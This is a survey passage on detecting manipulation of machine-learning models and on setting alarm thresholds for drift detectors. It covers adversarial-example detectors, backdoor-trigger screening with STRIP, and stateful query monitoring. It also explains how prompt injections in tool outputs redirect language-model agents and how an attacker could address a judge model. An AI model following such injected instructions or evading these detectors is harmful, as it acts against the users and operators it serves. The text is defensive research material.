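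Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) report in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* that several earlier reviews sorted detectors by whether they learn from attacks or only from normal data. Designers who use only normal data don't have to guess the attacker's method, but they need some other reason to expect altered inputs to stand out.

### Distance from normal data

The usual reason for expecting manipulation detectors to work is the manifold assumption, which Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples*. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit consists of 784 numbers, and nearly all combinations of 784 numbers look like noise. The assumption is that the pictures people produce lie on a few connected surfaces, or manifolds, with far fewer than 784 dimensions. Moving along the surface for the digit 7 changes its slant or size, while moving to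 another surface may change the digit.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) use this in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* to explain why an attack should leave a trace. Meaningful changes move a picture along the surfaces where normal data lie. An adversarial change has no meaning to a person, who still sees a 7, so it must push the picture off those surfaces. A detector could then measure how far an input lies from normal data.

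The argument is plausible for faint patterns of pixels, but it doesn't cover every way to mislead a model. An attacker could look for a natural but sloppy handwritten 7 that the model misclassifies. Meng and Chen exclude this case by definition, because they call an input adversarial only if it does not occur naturally. The assumption seems weaker still for tabular data. If an applicant reports an income of 32,000 instead of 29,000, the application may look just like thousands of honest ones.

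Kernel density measures how closely normal examples surround an input. Feinman and colleagues compute it in the network's last hidden layer, the one before the output, because they expect the classes to have simpler shapes there than among the raw pixels. If the model classifies an input x as a 7, the detector compares its activations, φ(x), with those of the training images of 7s:

density(x) = average of exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²) over all training examples xᵢ of the predicted class

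This is the same kind of kernel as in maximum mean discrepancy, but it compares a single input with a group. Suppose there are only three training images of 7s and σ is 1. A normal 7 at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1 from them has a density of 0.50. An altered 1 that the model misclassifies as a 7, at distances of 2, 2 and 3, has a density of 0.01. The detector raises an alarm when the density is too low. As with maximum mean discrepancy, σ must be neither too small nor too large.

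Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where an altered input can end up. It may be far from the normal examples of the predicted class, where the density is low, close to them and also near the boundary at which the model's answer changes, or in a pocket close to them but far from the boundary. Density works well only in the first case. When the researchers followed a few digits through a step-by-step attack, the density for the wrong class usually rose as the attack went on. This fits their account of how altered inputs move, but also suggests that an attacker could make an input less conspicuous by pushing it further into the wrong class.

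Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) considers how the distances to an input's neighbours are spread. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start from the growth of volume with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the length it covers on a line, quadruples the area on a flat surface and multiplies the volume in ordinary space by eight. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the outer edge, so the neighbours of a point tend to be about equally far away. The detector finds the k nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ to r_k, and estimates the number of dimensions from them:

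LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k) over the k neighbours)

Four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an LID of 1.7, while four at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give an LID of 8.5.

Altered inputs should have a higher LID because an attacker can usually change every pixel independently, so the alteration isn't confined to the few directions in which normal images vary. The neighbours of an altered input may also come from the surfaces of several classes, which together fill more dimensions than any single one. Ma and colleagues illustrate how LID differs from density with two points that have the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their neighbours. The normal point has an LID of about 1.5, and the adversarial point has an LID of about 4.4.

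To save computation, the detector searches for neighbours in a random batch of training examples instead of the whole training set. Ma and colleagues found that 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 could be enough. The detector computes one LID value per layer and passes the values to a classifier trained on normal, altered and randomly noisy images. The noise is the same size as the alterations, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag every changed image. Although the LID values are based on normal data, the classifier is trained on attacks and may still depend on which ones it has seen.

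*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) describes two further ways to use the layers. One is the Mahalanobis detector, from earlier work, which fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the activations of normal inputs. It then measures how far a new input's activations lie from that distribution, taking into account that activations vary more in some directions than in others. This method assumes that the activations of normal inputs are roughly Gaussian.

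The detector by Karkar and colleagues follows an input's path through the network. An altered picture of a cat starts out close to normal pictures of cats, but the model ends up placing it among pictures of dogs, so at some layer it must move differently from the normal cat pictures. The detector records the size and direction of each step as two numbers per block of layers. A network with 50 blocks gives 100 numbers, which are quick to compute. A classifier trained on normal and altered images then uses these numbers to decide whether the path is suspicious. Karkar and colleagues also change how the main model is trained, so that normal inputs follow more regular paths and irregular ones are easier to recognize. An operator who cannot retrain the model would not get this improvement.

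### Disagreement after simplifying or cleaning the input

An attacker often adjusts an image very precisely, and a precise adjustment may stop working if the image changes slightly. Feature squeezing tests this by removing detail that the model should not need. It has four steps:

1. The model predicts the class of the original image.
2. The detector makes a simplified, or squeezed, copy, and the same model predicts its class.
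3. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. The sum, called the L1 distance, is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if the model is certain of a different class each time.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen on clean images.

The table shows invented predictions for a normal photograph of a stop sign and for an altered one that the model misclassifies as a speed-limit sign.

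| Image | Stop sign | Speed limit | Other | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, original | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | |
| Normal, squeezed | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Altered, original | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | |
| Altered, squeezed | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.74 |

With a threshold of 1.2, for example, the detector would flag only the altered photograph. It doesn't need to know which prediction is right.

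Xu and colleagues use two kinds of squeezing. The first reduces the number of possible values for each pixel. To leave i bits per pixel, the detector multiplies the pixel's value, which lies between 0 and 1, by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black (0) or white (1). If an attacker raises a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the alteration disappears because both values round to 0.

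Rounding does not help if the attacker changes a few pixels drastically, because a black pixel turned white stays white. The second kind of squeezing, smoothing, handles this case better. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in a small window around it. If an attacker sets the middle pixel in a window of nine to 1 and the other eight have values of 0.2 or 0.3, the median is still 0.2 or 0.3, so the filter removes the attacker's change. Xu and colleagues also use a smoothing method that averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

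An operator doesn't know which attack to expect, so the detector can use several squeezers and keep the largest distance. This makes it more likely that at least one squeezer undoes the alteration. It also makes false alarms more likely, because the largest distance for a normal image comes from whichever squeezer damages it most. With three squeezers, the model makes four predictions for each image.

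Feature squeezing relies on two assumptions, that squeezing undoes the attacker's change and that it leaves the model's answer on normal images nearly the same. These are hard to satisfy together, because stronger squeezing removes more of the alteration but also more of the picture. On small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues found that their model classified 94.8% of ordinary images correctly without squeezing, 93.1% after rounding to four bits per colour, and 89.3% after median smoothing with a two-by-two-pixel window. A model that has to tell similar bird species apart by fine markings would probably lose more accuracy.

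The detector must compare the two predictions, because squeezing alone would give attackers a new way to fool the model. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels all have values of 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but one-bit rounding can turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. A system that used only the squeezed copy would accept that picture. Comparing the predictions exposes the attack, because the model's output for the grey image is very different from its output for the black-and-white one.

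Xu and colleagues think squeezing could work on other kinds of data, though they tested it only on images. For example, a lender could round incomes to the nearest thousand and check whether the decision changes. If a broker had raised an income just enough to win approval, rounding might reverse the decision. But rounding would also reverse decisions for many honest applicants near the limit, and it would not undo a large false increase.

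MagNet replaces the fixed filters with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. Meng and Chen train it only on normal images, so it should rebuild these well and others badly. The first of MagNet's two signals is the reconstruction error, the distance between an image and its rebuilt copy. MagNet measures this distance in two ways, as the sum of the pixel errors and as the square root of the sum of their squares. Compared with the second measure, the first gives more weight to widely spread alterations and less to concentrated ones. For example, if 100 pixels are each off by 0.01, the first measure is 1 and the second is 0.1, but if a single pixel is off by 0.5, both are 0.5.

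A faint alteration may cause only a small reconstruction error, so MagNet also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions for the original and the rebuilt copy differ. This is close to feature squeezing, with the autoencoder as the squeezer, but when the model is very confident, the two predictions can look almost identical even if the raw scores differ. For example, if the raw scores for two classes are 20 and 5 for the original, and 12 and 6 for the copy, the model converts them into probabilities of nearly 100% and 99.8% for the leading class. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a constant before converting them. If the constant is 10, the probabilities are 82% and 65%, which are easier to tell apart.

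MagNet rejects an image if any of its detectors flags it. Otherwise it passes the rebuilt copy to the classifier. Rebuilding is meant to remove any alteration too faint to detect. Meng and Chen also propose training many different autoencoders and choosing one at random for each session or image, so that an attacker cannot tailor an image to a particular one. Both detection and rebuilding rely on the manifold assumption, because the autoencoder has to learn what normal images look like. Feature squeezing uses fixed transformations instead of an autoencoder, so it needs no training but cannot adapt to the kind of image the model receives.

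Feinman and colleagues' second signal comes from disturbing the model instead of the image. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of a network. The detector runs the model 50 times on the same input, with different units switched off each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. They expect altered inputs to lie in regions where the model has learned little and its answers are unstable. This can expose inputs near the boundary between two classes, which density alone may miss. It would not help detect an input for which the model gives the same wrong answer whichever units are off.

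### Sequences of queries

Attackers who cannot look inside a model have to experiment, and most of their attempts fail. Xu and colleagues note that an attacker may need only one success, such as a malicious program that a virus scanner accepts, but that the operator is much better off if a detector can notice the failed attempts. Detectors built to do this are called stateful because they keep a record of past queries and use it to score each new one.

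Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed such a detector for images in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). For each account, it stores a short list of numbers per query instead of the image itself. A neural network called a similarity encoder produces these numbers and is trained to give similar ones to an image and slightly changed copies of it. When a new query arrives, the detector computes the query's average distance from the k most similar queries in the account's history and raises an alarm if the average is too small.

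Averaging the distances keeps the detector from flagging customers who occasionally repeat a query. Suppose k is 50, the threshold is 0.5, unrelated photographs are at a distance of 1 from each other, and near-copies are at a distance of about 0. If a customer uploads the same photograph for the third time, the nearest 50 stored photographs include two near-copies and 48 unrelated ones, so the average is 0.96. An attacker who keeps varying one photograph falls below the threshold after 26 stored near-copies. The detector would also flag the dishonest broker with a thousand versions of one loan application, provided that the encoder suits tabular data.

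A query history for each account is of little use against an attacker who opens a hundred accounts. Blacklight, which Li, Shan and colleagues introduced in 2020, therefore compares each new query with those of all users. To do this quickly, it stores a fingerprint of each image. It rounds the pixel values, so that small alterations tend to disappear, and cuts the image into many overlapping segments. It then turns each segment into a hash, a code that is the same for identical segments but completely different if the segments differ at all. The fingerprint is a small, fixed number of these codes. Blacklight flags a new image if it shares enough codes with any earlier one, which takes far less work to check than measuring the distance to every stored image. A secret value used in the hashes makes it hard for an attacker to work out which segments the fingerprint includes.

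PRADA, by Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), is meant to detect attackers who try to copy a model by training their own on its outputs. Such attackers often make artificial queries by changing a few real examples in regular steps. PRADA stores each client's queries and, for each new one, computes the distance to the nearest earlier query that the model put in the same class. It then tests whether these distances follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The distances between an honest client's photographs should roughly follow this curve, whereas regular steps produce many nearly equal distances and therefore a sharp peak. PRADA can thus raise an alarm even if no two queries are close enough to count as copies.

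All three detectors depend on an attack taking many queries that are related in a way honest ones are not. This assumption fits attackers who search by trial and error. But Aldahdooh and colleagues describe attackers who build a substitute model and prepare the altered image on it, because images that fool one model often fool another. The protected model may then receive only the finished image. Honest use can also look like an attack. A security camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, and a loan applicant may correct the same form several times. An operator would have to exempt such uses or accept more false alarms.

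### Inputs with a hidden trigger

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu et al., 2019) proposed a detector for inputs that contain a backdoor trigger. The detector blends the incoming image separately with randomly chosen clean images and records the model's prediction for each blend. A picture of a stop sign blended with pictures of a bus, a tree and a dog should produce varied, uncertain predictions. If the picture contains a trigger, such as a small yellow square that the model has learned to associate with "speed limit", the model may predict "speed limit" for nearly every blend.

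STRIP measures the uncertainty of each prediction by its entropy and averages the result over all blends:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p, added up over the classes

If the model gives three classes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.49 bits, compared with 0.09 bits for probabilities of 0.99, 0.005 and 0.005. The detector flags an input if its average entropy is unusually low. Feature squeezing does the opposite and flags predictions that change too much. A detector built for ordinary adversarial examples may therefore miss a backdoor, whose effect can survive squeezing.

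STRIP needs only a set of clean images and the model's predictions, but it has to run the model once for every blend. It assumes that the trigger works on any image and still works after blending. A faint trigger could fade in the blend, and a trigger designed to work only on stop signs could fail once the stop sign is blended with an image of a bus. A normal image can also dominate its blends if it shows one large, unmistakable object.

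The same idea can be applied to tabular data if the detector swaps fields instead of blending pixels. In the earlier example of an employer code that makes a lender's model predict "repaid", the detector could replace random fields of a suspicious application with values from other applicants. If the model still predicted "repaid" whatever the income and credit history, the remaining fields would be worth checking. The cause might be the employer code, or just a very low loan amount.

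### Prompt injection

Text has no obvious equivalent to the faint pixel patterns that can fool image models. A prompt injection is usually readable, and it works because a language model can follow instructions wherever they appear. The problem is most serious for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email search or a calendar to carry out tasks. Anyone who can write an email or a calendar entry can influence what a tool returns to the agent. A detector therefore screens each tool output before the agent reads it, or examines the model's internal response to it. The main kinds of detector differ in the input they receive.

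| Detector | What it receives | How it forms the score | Access to the protected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | Usually only the text to be screened | Learned probability of an injection | None |
| Language model as judge | The text and, if the operator provides it, the user's request | Probability of "Yes" relative to "No" | None |
| Activation probe | The protected model's activations after it reads the prompt | Logistic regression on the activations | Internal activations |

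The small classifiers are language models trained to label text as harmless or hostile. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examined 15 of them, most with well under a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They need little computing power and no change to the agent. Each one can read only a limited length of text at a time, between 512 and 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) in Liu's collection, so operators have to split longer documents. An instruction that falls across a split could then look harmless in both pieces.

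A small classifier relies on injections differing from ordinary text in much the same way as they did in its training data. Liu concludes that the form of the training texts matters a great deal. A classifier trained on short user prompts may have learned little about what a bank's transaction record normally looks like, with or without an injection.

A detector may not be able to identify manipulation from the text alone. Suppose an agent finds an email that reads "Please forward the latest invoice to this address." The agent should not forward anything if the user asked for a summary of unread emails, but forwarding the invoice may be right if the user asked it to deal with whatever the accountant needs. A classifier that receives only the email has to give it the same score in both cases.

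A language model used as a judge can take the user's request into account. Liu gives a general-purpose model the request and one tool output, and asks whether the output contains an attempt to make the assistant go beyond that request. The score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to its first word:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.36 and "No" has 0.24, counting spelling variants, the score is 0.6. The operator can compare this score with a threshold, which a plain yes or no would not allow.

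The judge can detect only what the question covers. Some injections leave the user's task in place but change how the agent performs it, for example by telling it to write the answer backwards. It isn't clear whether this goes beyond the request, and Liu notes that the question suits some of the attackers' goals better than others. The approach also works only if the judge assesses the suspicious text rather than follows it. The judge is itself a language model, so an attacker could add a sentence addressed to it.

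The distinction between classifiers and judges is loose. One small classifier in Liu's study, Sheltron, also accepts labels for the source of a text and has an undocumented field for the user's goal. Such a field helps only if the classifier has learned to use it.

Activation probes read the protected model's own response to the text. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) runs a prompt through a language model and records the activations in its last layer at the last token of the user's message. The model reads from left to right, so the activations at this point can reflect everything that came before. They form a long list of numbers, h, and a logistic regression turns them into a score:

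score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. The probe learns w and b from prompts that people have labelled malicious or harmless, while the language model stays unchanged. Since the model has to read the prompt anyway, the probe adds very little computation. It can raise an alarm before the model begins to answer.

Choosing the layer and token takes some trial and error. Fomin found that a slightly earlier layer worked a little better overall, but no single position was best for every collection of attacks, and some were easier to detect at a later token.

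A probe can use more context than a detector that receives only a passage of text. Fomin points out that Prompt Guard 2 and LlamaGuard, two text-only detectors from Meta, have no input for the descriptions of an agent's tools, which may be necessary to recognize an attack on the agent. If these descriptions are part of the model's prompt, they affect the activations that the probe reads. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

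A probe relies on the model representing malicious and harmless prompts differently enough for a weighted sum of activations to separate them. But the weighted sum may reflect a difference unrelated to malice. If all the harmless training texts are business emails and all the malicious ones come from a collection of role-playing prompts, a probe can separate them perfectly by detecting emails. Fomin looks for such shortcuts by breaking the activations into more interpretable features, retraining the probe with one collection left out at a time, and checking which features lose their weight. A feature that matters only when a particular collection is included probably identifies the collection rather than the attack.

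## How alarm thresholds are set

Operators set the threshold of a drift or manipulation detector by following a rule of thumb, calculating a p-value, taking a quantile of its scores on clean data, or choosing a mean time between false alarms.

### Rules of thumb

The best-known rule of thumb is for the PSI. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces it to a 1994 book by E. M. Lewis. Under this rule, a PSI below 0.1 calls for no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, replaces the 0.25 limit with 0.2, a threshold Singh also used.

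Fixed limits are easy to explain, but they ignore sample size. When Potgieter and colleagues simulated samples of 50 borrowers without any drift, using ten equal bins, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of the samples. In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) simulated a million samples of each size, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 borrowers, and the PSI never reached even 0.1.

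Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real but moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. The index reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but in only 0.03% of samples of 500. They count both results as failures of the rule. The second is less clearly a failure, because the 0.25 threshold is meant for large changes and the larger samples only gave a more accurate estimate of a moderate one.

### p-values

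A p-value is the probability that a batch without drift would score at least as high as the new one, and it takes the sample size into account. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

The operator can derive this probability from theory for some scores and simulate it for others. To simulate it, du Pisanie and colleagues draw a random sample from the reference distribution, as large as the new batch, and compute its score. They repeat this many times, and the score that 95% of the samples stay below is the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate. The number of repetitions limits how small a p-value a simulation or permutation test can measure. With 100 permutations, as in Singh's study, the p-value moves in steps of about 1%, so the test cannot distinguish 0.4% from 0.7%.

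In large samples, p-values cause the opposite problem to rules of thumb, because a test can detect very small changes but doesn't measure whether they matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example in which men made up 50% of 100,000 past customers and 50.5% of 100,000 current ones. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a detector with a 5% significance level would raise an alarm over a change that they think most practitioners would ignore.

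One remedy is to test whether the change exceeds a tolerance. Du Pisanie and Visagie let the business choose the largest acceptable relative change in any bin. With a 20% limit, a bin that held 10% of customers may now hold between 8% and 12%. Potgieter and colleagues set two limits, one for closer monitoring and one for rebuilding the model, and control the chance of error at each. But they recommend a tolerance that is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. In their examples, it is about four percentage points per category for 50 borrowers in five categories, and 0.15 points for 10,000 borrowers in 20. A bank that followed this recommendation for a very large portfolio could still get alarms about trivial changes.

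### Quantiles of scores on clean data

Manipulation detectors usually have no theoretical distribution for their scores, so their designers run the detector on inputs they believe are clean and choose the threshold that gives an acceptable false-positive rate. With 10,000 clean images, setting the threshold at the 500th-highest score gives a rate of about 5%, and setting it at the 100th-highest gives about 1%. A rate of 0.01%, the rate needed in the earlier base-rate example, would depend on the single highest score. One odd photograph could then determine the threshold, so rates this low require far more clean data.

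The method also works for drift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split their reference data at random 100 times, run the drift test on each split, and use the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the alarm level. This corrects for tests whose p-values are too high or too low on a particular dataset. However, the level depends on only about five of the 100 splits, so even if the splits were independent, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere between 2% and 9%.

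### Mean time between false alarms

For a detector that runs continuously, such as CUSUM, the operator can choose an acceptable average time between false alarms, then adjust the threshold until the detector matches it on real or simulated clean data. This avoids the need for a false-positive rate per batch, since continuous monitoring has no natural batches.

The settings in the earlier CUSUM example, with a threshold h of 2.5, produce a false alarm about every 500 results on average if the error rate stays at its normal 10%. Raising h to 4.5 extends that interval to about 10,600 results but also delays detection. If the error rate jumps to 30% while S is zero, the alarm takes about 21 results on average with the lower threshold and about 40 with the higher one. The higher threshold therefore makes the false-alarm interval about 21 times as long and roughly doubles the delay, which is a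 good trade-off if labels arrive quickly. The intervals vary a lot, so an operator should still expect some false alarms much sooner than the 10,600-result average.

### Many tests at once

Singh's dataset has 14 features. If a detector tests each one at the 5% level and the features are independent, the chance of no alarms on a normal day is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The detector therefore raises at least one false alarm on about 51% of normal days, or 15 days a month.

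The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. A feature then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 5% / 14, or 0.36%, and the chance of any false alarm on a normal day falls to just under 5%. The correction also makes real changes harder to detect. Suppose the share of a lender's applicants who are under 25 rises from 20% to 25%. In a batch of 400, a test at the 5% level would detect this about 70% of the time, but a test at the corrected level would detect it only about 35% of the time.

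The correction is stricter than necessary if the tests overlap. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt give the example of a two-class model, where the probability of "repaid" is always one minus the probability of "default". Testing both probabilities is the same as running one test twice, so the corrected false-positive rate is 2.5% instead of the intended 5%. Correlated features have a similar but weaker effect.

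Ba uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to monitor many features. The procedure sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 5% / 14, the second-lowest with twice that, and so on. It flags every feature up to the last one that passes. If two features have p-values of 0.6%, Bonferroni flags neither, while Benjamini–Hochberg flags both, because the second-lowest only has to be below 0.71%. The procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, rather than the chance of any false alarm. This suits an analyst who will examine several features anyway.

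### Tests for continuous checking

Repeating the same test as data accumulate also makes false alarms more likely. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated ten times on a sample that grows by equal steps, has about a 19% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and it is certain to raise one eventually if the checks never stop.

eBay ran into this problem when monitoring its experiments on users. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation*, describe an early detector that used t-tests to check whether the test group and the control group had the right relative sizes. It raised a great many false alarms, so they replaced it with sequential tests, which allow for repeated checking. DDM has the same weakness because it applies its threshold after every result. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, found that DDM with its default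 settings raised an alarm in 80% of runs without drift.

An e-process treats monitoring as a fair bet. Suppose a model's normal error rate is 10% and the operator wants to notice a rise to 30%. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and, before each result, bets that errors have become more common. An error multiplies the capital by 3 (30% / 10%), and a correct answer multiplies it by 7/9 (70% / 90%). If the error rate is still 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the gambler's expected profit is zero.

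In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. An operator who raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 times its starting value can therefore check after every result and still keep the total chance of a false alarm to at most 5%. The table applies this to the series of results from the CUSUM example.

| Result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
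|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Capital | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1.81 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.99 | 1.55 | 4.65 | 13.9 | 10.8 | 32.5 |

The capital passes 20 at the thirteenth result, which is also when CUSUM raised its alarm. After a long stable period, the capital would take longer to reach 20. If the model first makes 10 errors in 100 results, the capital falls to about 0.000009. If the error rate then rises to 30%, the gambler needs about 95 more results to reach 20, compared with about 20 when starting from 1. CUSUM avoids this delay because it cannot fall below zero, but the same floor prevents it from limiting the total chance of a false alarm.

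Oda starts new e-processes at intervals and divides the 5% among them, so some always have a short history. The operator also has to reserve part of the 5% for monitoring after each alarm, because otherwise the guarantee only lasts until the first alarm.

Oda compared an e-process with repeated testing on artificial data. In borderline cases, repeated testing reached a firm decision in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between two opposite conclusions. The e-process raised no false alarms. How much slower it was is less clear. Oda says its delay was 20% longer than with repeated testing, but elsewhere reports delays 1.8 to 2.6 times as long on clear cases.

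Conformal test martingales apply the same betting idea without requiring a known error rate. The detector measures how strange each new input is, for example by its distance from earlier inputs, and computes the share of earlier inputs that were at least as strange. Without drift, this share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the share is below 0.5 and by 0.5 if it is above. Eight inputs in a row from the stranger half would raise the capital from 1 to 25.6 and trigger an alarm if the threshold is 20. The guarantee holds only if the order of normal inputs carries no information. A lender's inputs would violate this condition if it always got more young applicants at weekends, even without any lasting drift.

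### The PSI threshold worked out

The PSI shows how much difference a calculated threshold can make. When the shares change only a little, ln(new share / reference share) is close to (new share − reference share) / reference share. The PSI is then close to the sum of (new share − reference share)² / reference share, which is the chi-square statistic divided by the sample size. For n new inputs, m reference inputs and no drift, this gives

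PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-square variable with (bins − 1) degrees of freedom

Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo and warns against leaving out 1/m when the reference is small. With five bins and two samples of equal size, that mistake raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 31%.

Nie and colleagues made the opposite choice when they used the formula to check whether eBay's software spread users evenly over 100 groups. Each group should receive exactly 1% of users, so 1/m should be zero, but they treated the reference as a sample, which doubled the threshold in their main comparison. Their PSI test raised no false alarms in 500 simulated cases without a fault, compared with 53 for the standard chi-square test, and it caught all 100 faults. The higher threshold probably explains most of the difference, because the two statistics are nearly identical in samples of about three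 million users, but Nie and colleagues present the result as an advantage of the PSI.

With ten bins, the chi-square variable has nine degrees of freedom and exceeds 16.9 in 5% of cases. If the reference is very large, the PSI threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is therefore 16.9 / n, where n is the batch size. That is 0.34 for a batch of 50, 0.085 for 200 and 0.0017 for 10,000, so no fixed limit gives a 5% rate at all three sizes. The figure of 16.9 also changes with the number of bins, falling to 9.5 with five bins and rising to 30.2 with 20 in simulations by du Pisanie and Visagie.

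The formula also gives the false-positive rate of a fixed threshold. With a batch of 50, the PSI passes 0.2 when the chi-square variable passes 10, which happens about 35% of the time. With 14 independent features, at least one passes 0.2 on 99.8% of days without drift. Singh measured this rate by drawing daily batches for 30 days from the Adult Income dataset, a standard collection of census records, without adding drift. The table compares Singh's averages over five repetitions with the formula's predictions, which assume a very large reference and an alarm whenever any feature passes 0.2.

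| Batch size | Chance per feature, by the formula | Alarm days in 30, by the formula | Alarm days in 30, measured by Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 29.9 | 30 |
| 100 | 1.8% | 6.7 | 29 |
| 150 | 0.04% | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.0008% | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

The formula agrees with Singh's result for batches of 50 but gives far too few alarms for larger batches. It is an approximation that underestimates how often small samples produce high values. For a threshold of 0.25 and a batch of 100, it gives a 0.3% chance of a false alarm, while Potgieter and colleagues measured 0.9% in their simulations. An error of this size is too small to explain the difference between seven alarm days and 29.

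Empty bins are a more likely cause. If every bin held a tenth of the reference data, as Singh intended, a batch of 100 would almost never leave one empty. But some features can't be divided that way. According to *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Minitab, identical values go into the same bin, so the bins may differ in size. For example, most people in the Adult Income data come from the United States, so one bin for country of origin must hold most of the records.

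Suppose a feature has one common value and nine rare ones that each make up 1% of the reference. A batch of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no examples of a given rare value. Software often replaces a share of zero with a tiny number to keep the PSI finite. If that number is 0.01%, each absent value adds 0.046 to the PSI. On average, absent values contribute 0.25 to the PSI in batches of 50, 0.15 in batches of 100 and 0.05 in batches of 200. Chance differences in the other bins add to these amounts. One or two features like this could produce alarms on most days with batches of 100 and on few days with batches of 200, as in Singh's results. Singh doesn't say how the software treated empty bins, so this explanation is a guess.

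Singh concludes that the PSI is suitable only for batches of more than about 200. The study has a single author and uses one dataset, and the cut-off would change with the number of features, the bins and how empty bins are handled. The warning about small batches is better supported, by both the formula and the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues.

The study's results on the Bonferroni correction are harder to accept. According to the text, the correction greatly reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD, but in the detailed tables, the number of alarm days is the same with and without it for all three detectors at every batch size. Even without the correction, KS raised alarms on 0.4 days or fewer in 30, although 14 independent tests at the 5% level should raise them on about 15 days. Perhaps the software corrected for multiple tests in both versions. Singh also gives the corrected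 level as 0.007, but 0.05 / 14 is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD test all features together, so they needed no correction for the number of features.

### Which data count as clean

Every method except the rules of thumb depends on data that represent normal conditions. Random splits of a reference sample, such as those of Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, show how much scores vary by chance but not how much one normal week differs from another, because each split mixes all the weeks together. A lender that set its threshold this way might get an alarm every December, when applicants always differ from those in June.

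The lender could instead compare each past week with the reference sample and set the threshold from those scores. That threshold would allow for ordinary seasonal changes, but a year provides only 52 scores, too few to estimate a 1% false-positive rate. Some of those weeks may also contain drift that nobody noticed, which would raise the threshold and hide similar drift later.

A threshold chosen on one set of data can fail on new data of the same kind. Oda rebuilt WATCH, a monitor based on conformal test martingales that Prinster and colleagues published in 2025, and looked for a threshold that raised no false alarms on a set of artificial streams without drift. Two of five further streams from the same source raised alarms at every threshold tested, up to 10,000. Five streams is a small sample, and Oda was comparing WATCH with his own competing method. The guarantee for fair bets also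 did not fully apply, because this version of WATCH used estimated weights and a CUSUM rule for its alarms.

Manipulation detectors receive a wider range of normal inputs. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary photographs may flag a far larger share of X-rays or screenshots, and a prompt-injection detector tuned on chat messages may react differently to invoices or computer code. Operators can check by measuring the false-positive rate separately for each kind of input. If the rates differ widely, each kind needs its own threshold, which requires enough clean examples of each.

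## What can be proved about detection

Changing a detector's threshold only trades false alarms against missed detections. Mathematical proofs set limits on this tradeoff. Some limits apply to every detector and others only to a particular type, but all rest on assumptions that real data may not meet.

### Concept drift without labels

All the label-free detectors described earlier miss concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, and no better design could fix this. Suppose half of a lender's applicants rent their homes and half own them, in both years:

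| | Renters who default | Owners who default |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 10% |
| This year | 10% | 20% |

A model trained on last year's data now ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but the applications look exactly as they did before.

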